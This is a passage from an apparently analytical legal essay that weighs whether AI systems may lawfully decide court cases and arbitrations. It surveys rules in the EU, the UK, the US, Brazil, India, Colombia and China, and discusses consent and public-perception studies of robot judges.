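Two scandals over public computer systems show how long such a mistake can last. Neither involved modern AI or an AI judge.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, looked for people who had under-reported their income while on welfare. It spread a person's annual income evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then claimed benefits with no income would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. The government then demanded money back unless the person could disprove the debt, often with payslips from years before.

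Appeals worked for some of the people who brought them. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government neither challenged these rulings nor stopped the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people could not rely on them. The government did not concede that the method was unlawful until November 2019, during a Federal Court case. By then it had used the method to claim more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people.

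The British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which Fujitsu supplied, showed false shortfalls in branch accounts. From 1999, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, the people who ran the branches, in cases that relied on its data. The courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office told many defendants that nobody else had reported problems. Some pleaded guilty to avoid prison. By January 2024, appeals had overturned only 93 of the convictions, and Parliament passed a law that May to quash hundreds more at once.

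The Post Office Horizon prosecutions complicate the argument for human judges, because magistrates, judges and juries made the same mistake in hundreds of separate trials. They made it because the evidence came from the same software. Replacing them with one model would have removed even the chance that some would be more sceptical than others.

Supporters of automation can reasonably reply that once somebody finds a systematic mistake, the court can correct it in every affected case. In 2020 Australia announced refunds of A$721 million for about 470,000 debts without requiring each person to appeal. A court that had kept its files and a copy of the model could search for every late list, run those cases again and write to the parties. It could not do anything similar for 90 scattered mistakes by different judges, most of which nobody would notice.

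The court would first have to find the mistake, and random audits are better suited to this than appeals because they include people who did not appeal. If a mistake affects 3% of cases, a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. If it affects only 100 claims in 100,000, the court would need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. The auditors would also have to recognise the mistake, and somebody would have to act on their findings. Australian government lawyers doubted the legality of averaging in 2014, but Robodebt began anyway.

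A law would probably have to let the court reopen finished cases without a request from either party. Landlords who had won under the faulty rule would have to repay money months or years later, unless the state paid the tenants instead. The court might not be able to give an evicted tenant the flat back, because another family could be living there.

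## Does the law require a human judge?

Few laws explicitly require a judge to be human, because most laws about judges were written when there was no alternative. Newer rules about AI often forbid software to decide cases alone, but many are guidance or administrative acts that the issuing bodies could withdraw. Some procedures for undisputed claims do let software issue a binding order, as long as anyone who objects gets a judge.

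### What counts as a tribunal

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, guarantees a fair hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law" and doesn't mention humans. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg came close to requiring human judges in *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v Iceland* (2020), where it held that a tribunal must consist of judges chosen on merit for their "technical competence and moral integrity". An AI might have the competence, but it is hard to see how a selection panel could assess its integrity. But the case concerned a minister who had departed from an expert committee's ranking of candidates, so the court had no reason to consider machines.

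*Artificial Intelligence in Courts and Dispute Resolution* argues that an autonomous judge would also fail the test of independence, because a programmer could change the outcome of a case by slightly altering the data. The objection is weaker if the court controls the model and the model is no longer updated.

The Convention lets a body other than a tribunal make the first decision in some cases. In *Öztürk v Germany* (1984), which concerned a driver fined 60 marks after hitting a parked car, the Strasbourg court accepted that officials may punish minor traffic offences if the driver can then take the case to a proper tribunal. It takes a similar approach to professional discipline, where the later tribunal must be able to reconsider both the facts and the law. This reasoning does not obviously depend on the first decision-maker being human. A speeding penalty issued by software would therefore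 probably satisfy Article 6 if the driver could easily get a full hearing before a judge.

Small claims are harder to automate this way because they start in court. In *De Cubber v Belgium* (1984), the Strasbourg court held that an ordinary court must itself meet Article 6, even if its decisions can be appealed. If a county court used software to decide the deposit dispute, someone could question whether the software was a tribunal. A public deposit scheme could use the same software and perhaps avoid that question, as long as either side could have the county court hear the case from the beginning.

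The parties may also have a right to be heard in person. In *Pönkä v Estonia* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because an Estonian court had decided a small claim on paper without giving reasons for not holding a hearing. A system that only reads files would have to hand cases that require a hearing to a human judge.

The *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), from the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ), call for "meaningful access to a human judge" and a ban on the "total automation of judicial decisions". CEPEJ also holds that judges should never have to justify departing from an AI's suggestion, the kind of pressure that China's FaXin system puts on judges.

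But the guidelines aren't binding, and they are hard to apply consistently. They recommend pilots in payment orders, small claims and standard fines where all the evidence is in documents, with a human approving every output. They also recommend using only interpretable models, whose decisions can be explained by how the model reached them. Current LLMs don't reliably meet this standard, so a strict reading would rule out the drafting tools that the pilots are meant to test.

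### High-risk doesn't mean banned

Judging isn't among the uses of AI that the EU's AI Act prohibits. The Act classifies AI as high-risk if courts use it "to assist a judicial authority" with legal research, interpreting the facts or applying the law to a case, according to the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, are also high-risk. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must manage risks, test accuracy, keep logs and make human oversight possible.

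The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* lists AI systems that generate payment orders, or decisions or draft decisions in small claims, as examples of high-risk AI. Neither use qualifies for an exemption, because both are so close to the decision. A tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the file and points out factual questions the judge has missed can be exempt. A court that had AI write the deposit judgment would therefore take on the full set of duties, while one that had the judge write it first and then used AI to check for the photograph of the window might not. This gives courts a modest incentive to let the judge decide first, which should also reduce anchoring.

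The word "assist" suggests that the legislators expected a judge at the end of the process. It gives vendors only a weak argument that software deciding cases alone escapes the duties that apply to software assisting a judge, because the listing includes systems used on a court's behalf, and the Commission's small claims example puts the word "draft" in brackets.

EU lawmakers were more explicit in the AI Act's preamble. According to *Recital 61*, "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". The EU's Court of Justice has long held, for example in *Nilsson* (1998), that a recital has no binding force of its own and can't override a law's articles. It can help a court interpret an unclear article.

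Article 14 matters most here. It requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system and override its output. A court could rely on the recital to conclude that oversight of an AI judge means a human decision in every case. The main argument against this is that Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm each match before anyone acts on it when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The legislators evidently knew how to require human confirmation of every result, and they didn't require it for courts. The recital therefore probably can't turn a duty of oversight into a ban on autonomous systems, although a judge who wanted to reject one would certainly cite it.

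None of the high-risk duties applies to courts yet. They were due in August 2026, but an EU regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

Some court software will stay outside the Act even then. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their output, and another recital explains that this excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. Recitals are normally used to clarify vague words in this way. If Estonia's payment order system only tracks deadlines and fills in templates, it isn't AI under the Act.

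### Orders that software may already issue

EU law expressly allows automation in one court procedure, the European payment order for cross-border debts. Before issuing an order, a court has to check that the application is complete and that the claim appears to be founded. The 2006 regulation says this examination "may take the form of an automated procedure". In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Area of Judicial Dispute Resolution*, Terekhov (2026) treats this provision as an example of AI use extending to decisions. Terekhov also notes that only courts have constitutional authority to administer justice for the state. The procedure respects that authority because a debtor who objects can have an ordinary court decide the claim.

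Article 92 of Germany's constitution entrusts judicial power to "the judges", which many German lawyers read as requiring humans. The country's code of civil procedure nevertheless allows machines to process domestic payment orders, and the law assigns the remaining work to court officers who aren't judges. Article 92 becomes relevant only if the debtor disputes the claim, because until then nobody has to judge between two sides.

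England has gone further in criminal law. The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 provides for automatic online convictions for minor offences that don't carry a prison sentence. A defendant who pleads guilty online can accept a conviction and a fixed penalty without a magistrate considering the case. Ministers choose the offences, and the government's first candidates included fare dodging and fishing without a licence. A court can set the conviction aside if it was unjust. This would be an autonomous decision with a right to human review, although the defendant has to choose it and only the penalty is left to dispute.

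Data protection law sets conditions for such procedures. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A judgment for £600 clearly has a legal effect. But the right has exceptions, and one applies where EU or national law authorises the decision and includes suitable safeguards. A parliament could therefore authorise automated small claims without breaching Article 22, as long as it protected the parties, most obviously by letting them contest the result before a human. (The article protects only individuals, so a lender that lost a case to the same software couldn't rely on it.)

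A human signature may not be enough to avoid Article 22. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice considered a German agency that calculates credit scores for banks. The agency argued that the banks made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. By the same reasoning, an AI's draft judgment might count as an automated decision if the judge almost always signed what the system produced. The Court of Justice hasn't applied the ruling to judges. A judge who had read the file could argue that a draft is very different from a credit score, but that would be much harder to argue for a judge who had to approve forty drafts in a morning.

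### Rules that forbid autonomous decisions

Several countries have adopted or proposed rules that leave the decision to a human judge. These rules differ in how binding they are and in what they forbid.

In Brazil, Article 10 of the Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) bans systems that don't allow human review of the results they propose, or that leave users absolutely dependent on those results. Taken alone, this would only require that review be possible, so it might allow AI to issue binding orders that a human reviews only on request. But according to Itabira Online, a judge must also interpret, verify and revise any AI-written draft, and remains fully responsible for the decision. Together with the logging and the preference for court-approved tools described earlier, this leaves no obvious way for AI to decide a case on its own. Luiz Fernando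 Bandeira de Mello, the council member who supervised the drafting of the resolution, promised that nobody would be judged by a robot.

India's proposed ban is more explicit. Regulation 20 of the Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) would impose an "absolute and non-derogable" prohibition on judicial outcomes that come from "Algorithmic Decision-Making alone". AI would also be barred from scoring the credibility of witnesses or predicting how a dispute will end. Judges couldn't excuse a plainly wrong decision by blaming a hallucination or an opaque system.

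The draft also contains a presumption in favour of adopting AI. Anyone using AI output must normally take reasonable care to verify it, but the responsible officer may waive this check by recording reasons in writing. The officer can't waive the "independent judicial evaluation" that Regulation 20 requires where the output concerns the decision itself. But a judge could in principle make an independent decision from an unchecked summary of the evidence. In the deposit dispute, an inaccurate summary of the tenant's messages could determine the outcome without anyone breaking the absolute rule.

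These draft regulations are not in force. The court published them on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 15 July. They will apply to each court only when the relevant chief justice issues a notification, and the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) still called them a draft on 24 November. In the meantime, Indian judges have a ruling to follow. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* reports that on 2 July the Supreme Court criticised two company law tribunals for relying on hallucinated material and held that AI may be used only "in aid of adjudication".

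Colombia's rule comes from its Constitutional Court and has a firmer basis. The court's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* concerned a mother who wanted her autistic son's health insurer to stop charging fees for his care. A judge in the case had asked ChatGPT questions and included the answers in the ruling. The Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached and justified the decision before using ChatGPT.

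The Corte Constitucional also set a limit for other judges. They may use AI as long as it doesn't replace work they can't delegate: interpreting the facts and evidence, giving reasons for the decision, and making it. This is stricter than requiring a human to decide, because a judge who chose the result but had an LLM supply the justification might still break the rule. Brazil's resolution, by contrast, allows AI drafts. The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura's *Circular PCSJC24-37* (2024) sent the ruling to judicial staff across Colombia.

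A later Colombian case applied the same principle without any rule about AI. Defence lawyers in a criminal trial in Cali found a draft judgment in the court's digital file before the trial had finished. The draft assessed the evidence, convicted their client and imposed 18 years in prison. The Supreme Court upheld the defendant's right to due process and an impartial trial, according to El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial*. The draft showed signs of AI use, but a conviction written before the closing arguments would have been just as unfair if the judge had written it without AI.

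A December 2022 opinion from China's Supreme People's Court forbids AI to replace judges in making decisions, however advanced the technology becomes, and makes judges responsible for the result. Users may decline an AI tool or stop using it at any time. On paper, the ban is as clear as India's, but the opinion allows AI results to serve as a reference for overseeing judges as well as for deciding cases. FaXin's alerts to supervisors may therefore comply with it, although they make the judge's freedom to ignore the AI less valuable.

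### England and Wales

The English judiciary's guidance on AI, updated in October 2025, holds judges personally responsible for anything produced in their name and advises against using public chatbots for legal analysis. It covers judges who use AI as a tool and doesn't address a court without a judge.

Legislation requires a human judge, but only by implication. The County Courts Act 1984 lists who can be a judge of the county court, and each entry begins with a "person" who holds an office such as district judge. Software can't hold any of these offices, so a county court couldn't issue AI judgments in contested cases under the current law. Parliament could change this with an ordinary Act, which would leave the choice with the public, as Briggs wants.

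Data protection law would be a smaller obstacle than in the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxes the British version of Article 22 so that organisations can make more automated decisions without special permission. People must still be able to contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive information such as health records, which could matter in a possession case that depends on a tenant's illness.

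### The American constitutional question

No American court appears to have decided whether the Constitution entitles a litigant to a human judge. Article III gives federal judicial power to courts whose judges "hold their Offices during good Behaviour" and receive a salary that Congress can't cut. These protections make sense only for people, but Article III doesn't govern state courts, which hear most eviction, debt and small claims cases.

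The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states, including their courts, to take a person's property or liberty without due process of law. The closest comparison is *North v. Russell* (1976), in which a Kentucky police court judge with no legal training had sentenced a man to jail for drunk driving. The US Supreme Court found no violation, because the defendant could have had an entirely new trial before a judge who was a lawyer. A state could defend an AI judge the same way if it offered everyone a new trial before a human. The opposing argument is that an untrained judge can still listen to a defendant and ask questions, so the case shows only how little legal knowledge due process requires.

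*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) sets the usual test for how much procedure a state owes someone. A court weighs the person's interest, the burden on the government, and the risk of a mistake, including how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk. This test favours automation more in a dispute over a $900 deposit than in an eviction. It also makes the answer depend partly on evidence about whether a human hearing reduces mistakes, since the hearing is a less valuable safeguard if it doesn't. An opponent of AI judges could reply that the test was designed to decide when a hearing is necessary, and assumes that a person will conduct it.

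Opponents could also cite *Morgan v. United States* (1936), where the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". In that case, the Secretary of Agriculture had fixed prices without considering the evidence himself. The court allowed subordinates to sift and analyse evidence for the decision-maker, which seems similar to using an AI summary, but it still required the decision-maker to consider the evidence. The ruling is thus a stronger argument against a judge who signs drafts without reading them than against an AI that has processed the whole file.

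The rulings on risk scores don't settle the main question either. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let a judge consider a secret commercial algorithm's score at sentencing, but only because the score had not determined the sentence. That suggests the court would have objected to a sentence set by the algorithm alone, but not necessarily to software calculating a late fee.

State constitutions may already rule out an AI judge. California's requires a superior court judge to have spent ten years as a member of the state bar or as a judge. The Los Angeles court that is testing drafts from the Learned Hand software therefore couldn't replace a judge with it unless voters amended the constitution. Elsewhere, court policy reserves decisions for human judges, though a policy is easier to change than a constitution. New York's chief administrative judge, Joseph Zayas, has said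 that AI is "not designed to replace human judgment, discretion, or decision-making", according to PYMNTS. No single body could impose such a policy on all American courts, and Ferrari and colleagues describe a patchwork of local pilots and experiments.

### Must an arbitrator be human?

Arbitration laws differ on this point, and some are surprisingly clear.

| Law | Must the arbitrator be a natural person? |
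|---|---|
| France, domestic arbitration | Yes |
| France, international arbitration | No express rule |
| Netherlands | Yes |
| Spain | Yes |
| Portugal | Yes |
| Scotland | Yes, and the parties can't agree otherwise |
| England and Wales | No express rule, but an arbitrator's authority "ceases on his death" |
| United States, Federal Arbitration Act | No express rule |
| UNCITRAL Model Law, the UN template that many countries follow | No express rule, but the arbitrator must sign the award |

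Legislatures that required arbitrators to be natural persons usually did so to exclude companies and institutions. But software isn't a natural person either, so an award by Arbitrus.ai in a Spanish or Scottish arbitration would be easy to challenge. Laws that don't specify whether an arbitrator must be a natural person are open to argument. References to an arbitrator's death or signature suggest that the drafters had a human in mind, but they don't prove that the drafters meant to exclude anything else.

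These differences matter most when the loser refuses to pay. The winner must then ask a court to enforce the award, often in another country, under the New York Convention of 1958. The court may refuse if the tribunal's composition breached the parties' agreement or, if they had no agreement on it, the law of the place of arbitration. This ground favors the winner if the parties chose an AI. But the court may also refuse if a court at the place of arbitration has set the award aside, or if enforcement would violate its own country's public policy. An award made by software in a country whose law doesn't address whether arbitrators must be human could therefore be enforceable there but not abroad. The AAA avoids most of this uncertainty by having a human arbitrator sign the award, but a signature doesn't guarantee enforcement, as the Quebec award based on invented cases showed.

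A result that didn't count as an award could still be enforced through a contract claim if the parties had promised to pay whatever sum the software calculated. A seller can sue in much the same way when a contract leaves the price to an independent valuer. A large company might accept having to sue, but the tenant would have to bring a claim for £623.67 in the county court, which arbitration was supposed to spare her.

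### Which bars a legislature could lift

| Source | Position on autonomous decisions | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| CEPEJ guidelines | Against, but not binding | CEPEJ |
| EU AI Act | Allows them on conditions, with a recital against | The EU's legislature |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Restricts them unless a law authorises them | The EU, or a national parliament using the exception |
| County Courts Act 1984 | Implies a human judge | The UK Parliament |
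| Brazil's Resolution 615 | Forbids them | The National Council of Justice |
| India's draft regulations | Would forbid them | The Supreme Court, before or after adoption |
| China's 2022 opinion | Forbids them | The Supreme People's Court |
| Natural-person rules in arbitration | Forbid them | National or regional parliaments |
| Colombia's T-323 ruling | Forbids them | The Constitutional Court, or a constitutional amendment |
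| German constitution, Article 92 | Probably forbids them in contested cases | Two thirds of both houses of parliament |
| California's constitution | Bars AI from a judge's office | The state's voters |
| European Convention, Article 6 | Undecided | The Strasbourg court, or the countries that signed it |
| US Constitution, due process | Undecided | The US Supreme Court, or a constitutional amendment |

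How strongly a rule is worded is a poor guide to how long it will last. India's draft ban is "absolute", but it would bind only the authorities acting under the regulations, and the court could delete that word before adopting them. In *Resolução n. 615/2025 do Conselho Nacional de Justiça sobre inteligência artificial*, Ramos classifies the Brazilian council's resolutions as administrative acts, although they influence how judges reason. The council could replace Resolution 615, as it replaced its 2020 rules on AI. If it did so to let AI decide cases, it would face a harder obstacle, because Brazil's constitution requires new career judges to have a law degree and pass a competitive examination.

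The United Kingdom has the fewest legal barriers, since no court can strike down an Act of Parliament. If Parliament authorised AI judges, an English court could declare the Act incompatible with Article 6, but the Act would remain in force. The losing party could still complain to the European Court of Human Rights, and international law would require the government to respond to a ruling against it.

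In countries with stricter constitutions, a legislature could still automate a great deal by changing who makes the first decision. For example, it could let an administrative body's software order a landlord to return £600, and give both sides a few weeks to demand that a judge decide the case. Courts would have to determine whether this demand was easy enough to make and whether the judge really decided the case afresh. An English-style appeal would probably not be enough, because it needs permission and usually only reviews the first decision.

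## Can the parties agree to be judged by a machine, and would they accept the result?

Under a law that lets software decide first, people who want a judge must ask for one afterwards. Another approach is to use software only if both sides have agreed to it. Parties can already agree to let a private arbitrator decide their dispute. Whether a similar agreement to use a machine is acceptable depends largely on what people know when they agree and what happens if they refuse. Even someone who agreed willingly may reject the result after losing.

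### Vos and the right to refuse

Sir Geoffrey Vos was Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, when he gave the speech *Justice for all, justice for the accused* in February 2026. He argued that most people are content with rougher justice in a dispute about £50 than in one about millions, and he expected them to want machines to decide minor disputes once they saw how much time and money this would save (Vos, 2026).

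Vos's predictions became more specific during the year. In April, Vos (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* that dedicated programs would decide many routine cases as reliably as judges. He expected courts to use them only with the parties' agreement at first, but said acceptance would soon become "automatic". In August, Vos (2026) said in the *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* that people would quite likely accept such decisions in small disputes "on economic grounds". He suggested that machines might start with calculations, such as damages for an injury.

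Vos would still not let a court impose a machine on anyone who objected. A government may use AI to set someone's pension, he argued in April, but a court's final decision is that person's last chance to challenge it. People should therefore give up a human decision only "with their eyes open", and only after Parliament has debated the change and passed a law. (He also doubts that an AI can be an impartial tribunal under the European Convention.)

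If agreement becomes automatic, as predicted, the safeguard will be hard to maintain, because many people will click "accept" as they do on a website, without considering what they are giving up. Even a careful person would struggle to make an informed choice. The tenant in the deposit dispute, for example, would need to know how often the machine gets disputes like hers wrong, and how often judges do. Nobody has measured this for disputes about what happened, and Vos acknowledged in August that most countries had neither built nor tested the models they would need. The tenant could find out the machine's price and speed, but not whether it was more likely than a judge to find in her favour about the window.

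His main evidence that people already accept machine decisions is eBay, which he says handles 60 million disputes a year and resolves 90% of them without human intervention. This shows that people will use a fast, free procedure for small purchases. It is weaker evidence that they would accept a machine's judgment, because eBay also encourages buyers and sellers to settle, and a dissatisfied buyer can still go to court.

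### Briggs and the public's choice

Briggs calls the use of AI judges a democratic question because taxpayers would have to pay for the human alternative. He guesses that the average taxpayer would let a robot decide a dispute over a second-hand kettle but would, for now, want a human judge if the case threatened someone's liberty, home, access to their children or financial survival. He thinks the line between these cases is hard to define and may move. His guess comes from discussions during his review of the civil courts ten years ago, not from a survey.

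The two judges mostly agree, since Vos also wants legislation. They would disagree if Parliament made machine decisions compulsory for, say, all claims under £1,000. The public would have chosen through its representatives, as Briggs wants, but a tenant who objected would lose the choice that Vos wants to protect.

If the choice is left to voters, they might choose cheap justice for others that they would not want for themselves, because most of them are not in court and, as Vos himself observes, people take little interest in courts until they have a legal problem. Individual consent avoids this, but it gives each party a veto. In the deposit dispute, the landlord has the £900 and benefits from delay, so he has a good reason to refuse a quick decision. The machine would then be unavailable in many of the cases where speed mattered most. Individual consent also can't cover defendants who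 never respond, and most county court judgments are against them.

One solution is to let only the weaker party choose. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, where humans decide complaints against banks and insurers, works this way. If the customer accepts the ombudsman's final decision, it binds both sides. Otherwise, the customer can still sue. A similar rule for AI would stop a company from blocking a quick decision, and the customer could see the result before agreeing. But the rule would deny the company the free choice that Vos wants for everyone, and it would be harder to justify when the other party is a landlord with a single flat.

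Briggs's threshold also can't be just a sum of money. An eviction case would clearly need a judge, but a small debt can threaten someone's home too. In England and Wales, a county court judgment normally stays on a public register for six years unless the debtor pays within a month. Landlords and lenders can see the register, so a £400 judgment could lead a landlord to refuse someone their next tenancy.

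### Agreeing before there is a dispute

Two building companies that disagree about a late delivery can make a reasonably informed choice about whether to use the AAA's AI arbitrator, because they know what the dispute is about and what evidence they have. A company that refuses keeps its ordinary remedies. Vos sees no reason in principle to stop competent businesses from agreeing to this.

Consumers usually agree to arbitration before any dispute arises, when they accept a company's standard terms. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Fueled Alternative Dispute Resolution Is Law's Next Frontier* (2024), an opinion article by a lawyer who co-founded a legal AI company, predicts that large companies and "unwitting consumers" will be the first to adopt AI adjudication. It cites disputes involving Disney and Uber, neither of which had an AI arbitrator, as evidence of how far companies will go to avoid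 court.

In the Disney case, a man sued after his wife ate at a restaurant in a Disney complex in Florida and died of an allergic reaction. Disney argued that he had agreed to arbitration in 2019, when he signed up for a trial of its streaming service, and again when he used its website to buy park tickets. In the Uber case, a New Jersey couple suffered serious injuries in a crash during an Uber ride. They said their 12-year-old daughter had accepted Uber's updated terms on her mother's phone while ordering food.

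Of the two companies, only Uber forced people into arbitration, although the article states that both did. A New Jersey appeal court upheld Uber's arbitration clause in September 2024. Disney dropped its demand for arbitration a month earlier, after public criticism, so no court decided whether signing up for a trial of a streaming service could bind a customer to arbitrate.

Clauses like these could also commit people to an AI arbitrator they had never heard of. Many clauses adopt whatever version of an arbitration provider's rules applies when a dispute begins. If the provider changed its rules to send claims to an AI, someone who accepted the terms in 2019 could be bound to use a system that didn't exist then. The AAA currently avoids this by asking both sides to agree to its AI arbitrator in each case, but another provider might not.

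Vos's speeches lead to different answers on such clauses. In February he thought people should have a right to a human decision unless they had accepted another method "in advance", which, read literally, would include accepting a clause in standard terms. In August he required free and fully informed consent, which would rule out most of these clauses. The August test is better, because a customer can't weigh the risks of an unknown machine in a dispute that hasn't happened.

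Under the English Arbitration Act 1996, an arbitration clause doesn't bind a consumer if the claim is for £5,000 or less, because the law automatically treats the clause as unfair. So if the tenant's landlord lets flats as a business, he couldn't use the lease to force her to take her deposit claim to an AI arbitrator. American federal law has no such limit and generally enforces consumer arbitration clauses.

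### Consent and the queue

People who agree after a dispute has started aren't always choosing freely either. Suppose a court offered the tenant a free AI decision tomorrow or a paid hearing before a judge in 36 weeks. The extra option wouldn't in itself make her worse off, and she might be glad to have it. But the government that offered the machine would also decide how many judges to pay for, so it could get more people to choose the machine by letting the queue grow.

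The European Court of Human Rights has considered stronger kinds of pressure. In *Deweer v Belgium* (1980), the authorities told a butcher they would close his shop until his trial unless he paid a settlement. He paid, and the court held that he had not freely given up his right to a trial. In *Mutu and Pechstein v Switzerland* (2018), a speed skater had to accept an arbitration clause to compete professionally. The court treated the arbitration as compulsory and therefore required it to offer the guarantees of a fair trial.

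An eight-month wait puts less pressure on people than the loss of a livelihood, and many would reasonably choose a machine to avoid the wait. But a tenant who needs the £900 for her next deposit may not be able to wait. It would be fairer to charge the same for both procedures and guarantee a human hearing within a fixed time, such as three months. If most people still chose the machine, the government would have much better evidence that they wanted it.

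### How fair a robot court seems

People may also object to a machine's decision because the procedure seems unfair. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested this in two experiments with American adults. Each participant read one story, in which an arbitrator refused a man a refund for a $2,500 camera, a court denied him bail on a drugs charge, or a court gave him the maximum sentence for manslaughter.

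The researchers varied three other details at random:

- The decision-maker was a human or an algorithm, and the story described either one as highly competent.
- John did or did not have a hearing. Before the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words.
- The decision was or was not interpretable. If it was, anyone could work out how much each factor had mattered.

Participants then rated how much they agreed that the procedure was fair, from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, in September 2020, 1,710 participants rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human on average. The table gives the ratings for each story, calculated from the study's regression estimates.

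| Story | Human | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera refund, in arbitration | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Sentence for manslaughter | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

The gap was largest where the most was at stake, as we would expect from Briggs's threshold, but the differences between the three gaps could easily be due to chance. Participants were also rating how a stranger was treated, and might have chosen differently for themselves.

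Participants gave arbitration low fairness ratings whether a human or an algorithm decided. They rated an algorithm that sentenced a man to prison as fairer than a human arbitrator who refused a refund. The seller's terms required John to use arbitration, which may have seemed unfair in itself. But the stories differed in other ways, and Chen and colleagues did not design the experiment to test attitudes to arbitration.

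The second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story and had 5,086 participants. They rated the human judge 0.58 points fairer than the algorithm, a gap of roughly a third of a standard deviation. A hearing raised the fairness rating by 0.29 points and an interpretable decision raised it by 0.30, and these effects did not clearly differ between the human and the algorithm. An algorithm that offered both therefore seemed about as fair as a human who offered neither.

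This helps AI only where the human alternative is poor. An English small claims judge normally holds a hearing and explains the decision. The algorithm would still have been more than half a point behind a human who did both. It would do better against a default judgment, which involves neither a hearing nor an explanation. Current LLMs might not get the full benefit of an interpretable decision, because their written reasons don't reliably show what produced the result.

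Chen and colleagues attribute about 29% of the gap to beliefs about accuracy and 27% to beliefs about how thoroughly the decision-maker considered the facts. Doubts about whether the decision-maker understood John account for 12%, and doubts about whether John felt able to put his case account for only 2%. If AI proved more accurate and thorough than people expected, much of the gap might disappear. But these percentages assume that no unmeasured attitude influenced both the fairness ratings and the beliefs, which is a strong assumption that the researchers couldn't test. The experiments also predate ChatGPT, and people who use an LLM every day may now imagine a hearing before a machine differently.

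### Newer surveys

*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) reports a German survey from June 2025 that used a story much like the deposit dispute. The 488 participants read about a tenant and a landlord who consult AI, fail to agree and go to court, where another AI handles the dispute without a human judge. When asked whether the benefits of this outweighed the risks, their average answer was slightly favourable, at 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated AI legal advice almost the same, at 3.29.

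The risk participants mentioned most often was error, followed by the lack of a human element. The main benefits they mentioned were savings in time and money. Kieslich and colleagues called the procedure "mediation", which they defined to include both binding decisions and proposals. Some participants may therefore have been approving a suggestion that the tenant could reject.

American polls seem to contradict one another. 2Civility's *NCSC Survey Finds Public Trust in State Courts Remains Strong* reports that only 31% of people polled for the National Center for State Courts thought AI would help state courts work faster and more efficiently, while 18% didn't know. Michigan News Source reports that a majority in the center's annual survey considered AI in courts more harmful than helpful. But in The Harris Poll's *Americans' Verdict*, nearly half of Americans said they would prefer an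 AI judge to a human one if they were in court. The difference is probably due in part to the questions, since the center asked about AI in courts generally, whereas Harris asked people to choose between two judges. The Harris research also found that eight in ten thought the courts were biased.

People who expect bias from human judges may be more willing to accept a machine. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2024 American study by Kim and Peng in which people generally preferred human judges, but racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did. The German survey offers less support for this explanation. Neither experience of discrimination nor a low opinion of the country's legal system made people significantly more willing to accept AI, but believing that AI is fair did.

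None of these studies included people who had lost a real case to a machine. Someone who tells a pollster that a machine would be fairer might feel differently after it rejected their account of what happened.

### Acceptance and legitimacy

People accept a system if they use it and live with its decisions. The system is legitimate if it has a justified claim to bind them, which also depends on who authorised it and whether it treats them fairly. Acceptance and legitimacy often diverge. Australians repaid hundreds of millions of dollars under the unlawful Robodebt scheme, and some British sub-postmasters pleaded guilty to crimes they had not committed. Low appeal rates and good survey results therefore can't establish that an AI court is legitimate.

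A court could raise its ratings without becoming fairer. Chen and colleagues warn that designers might offer long hearings that never change the result, or soothing explanations that aren't true. The tenant might spend half an hour describing the leaking window to a sympathetic voice and leave satisfied, although what she said had no effect on the decision. To guard against this, the court could rerun a sample of cases without the oral evidence and publish how often the result changed.

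Conversely, people may resist a system that treats them well. Vos warned in April that machine decisions are likely to cause a lot of dissatisfaction unless courts introduce them carefully and by consent. He pointed out that people need far longer to come to terms with a decision than a machine needs to make it. Chen and colleagues add that people obey the law partly because they think it is fair, so a fairness gap might lead more of them to ignore judgments. That is plausible, but their experiments measured opinions rather than obedience.

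If the choice belongs to the public, the public has to know what courts are doing. Briggs therefore wants complete transparency about where AI assists judges and where it replaces them. Suppose Parliament approved AI decisions for disputes over kettles, and the courts then gradually extended them to rent arrears without announcing it. Tenants might still pay what the judgments ordered, but nobody would have voted for the change or agreed to it.

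## Are there parts of judging that no improvement in AI could take over?

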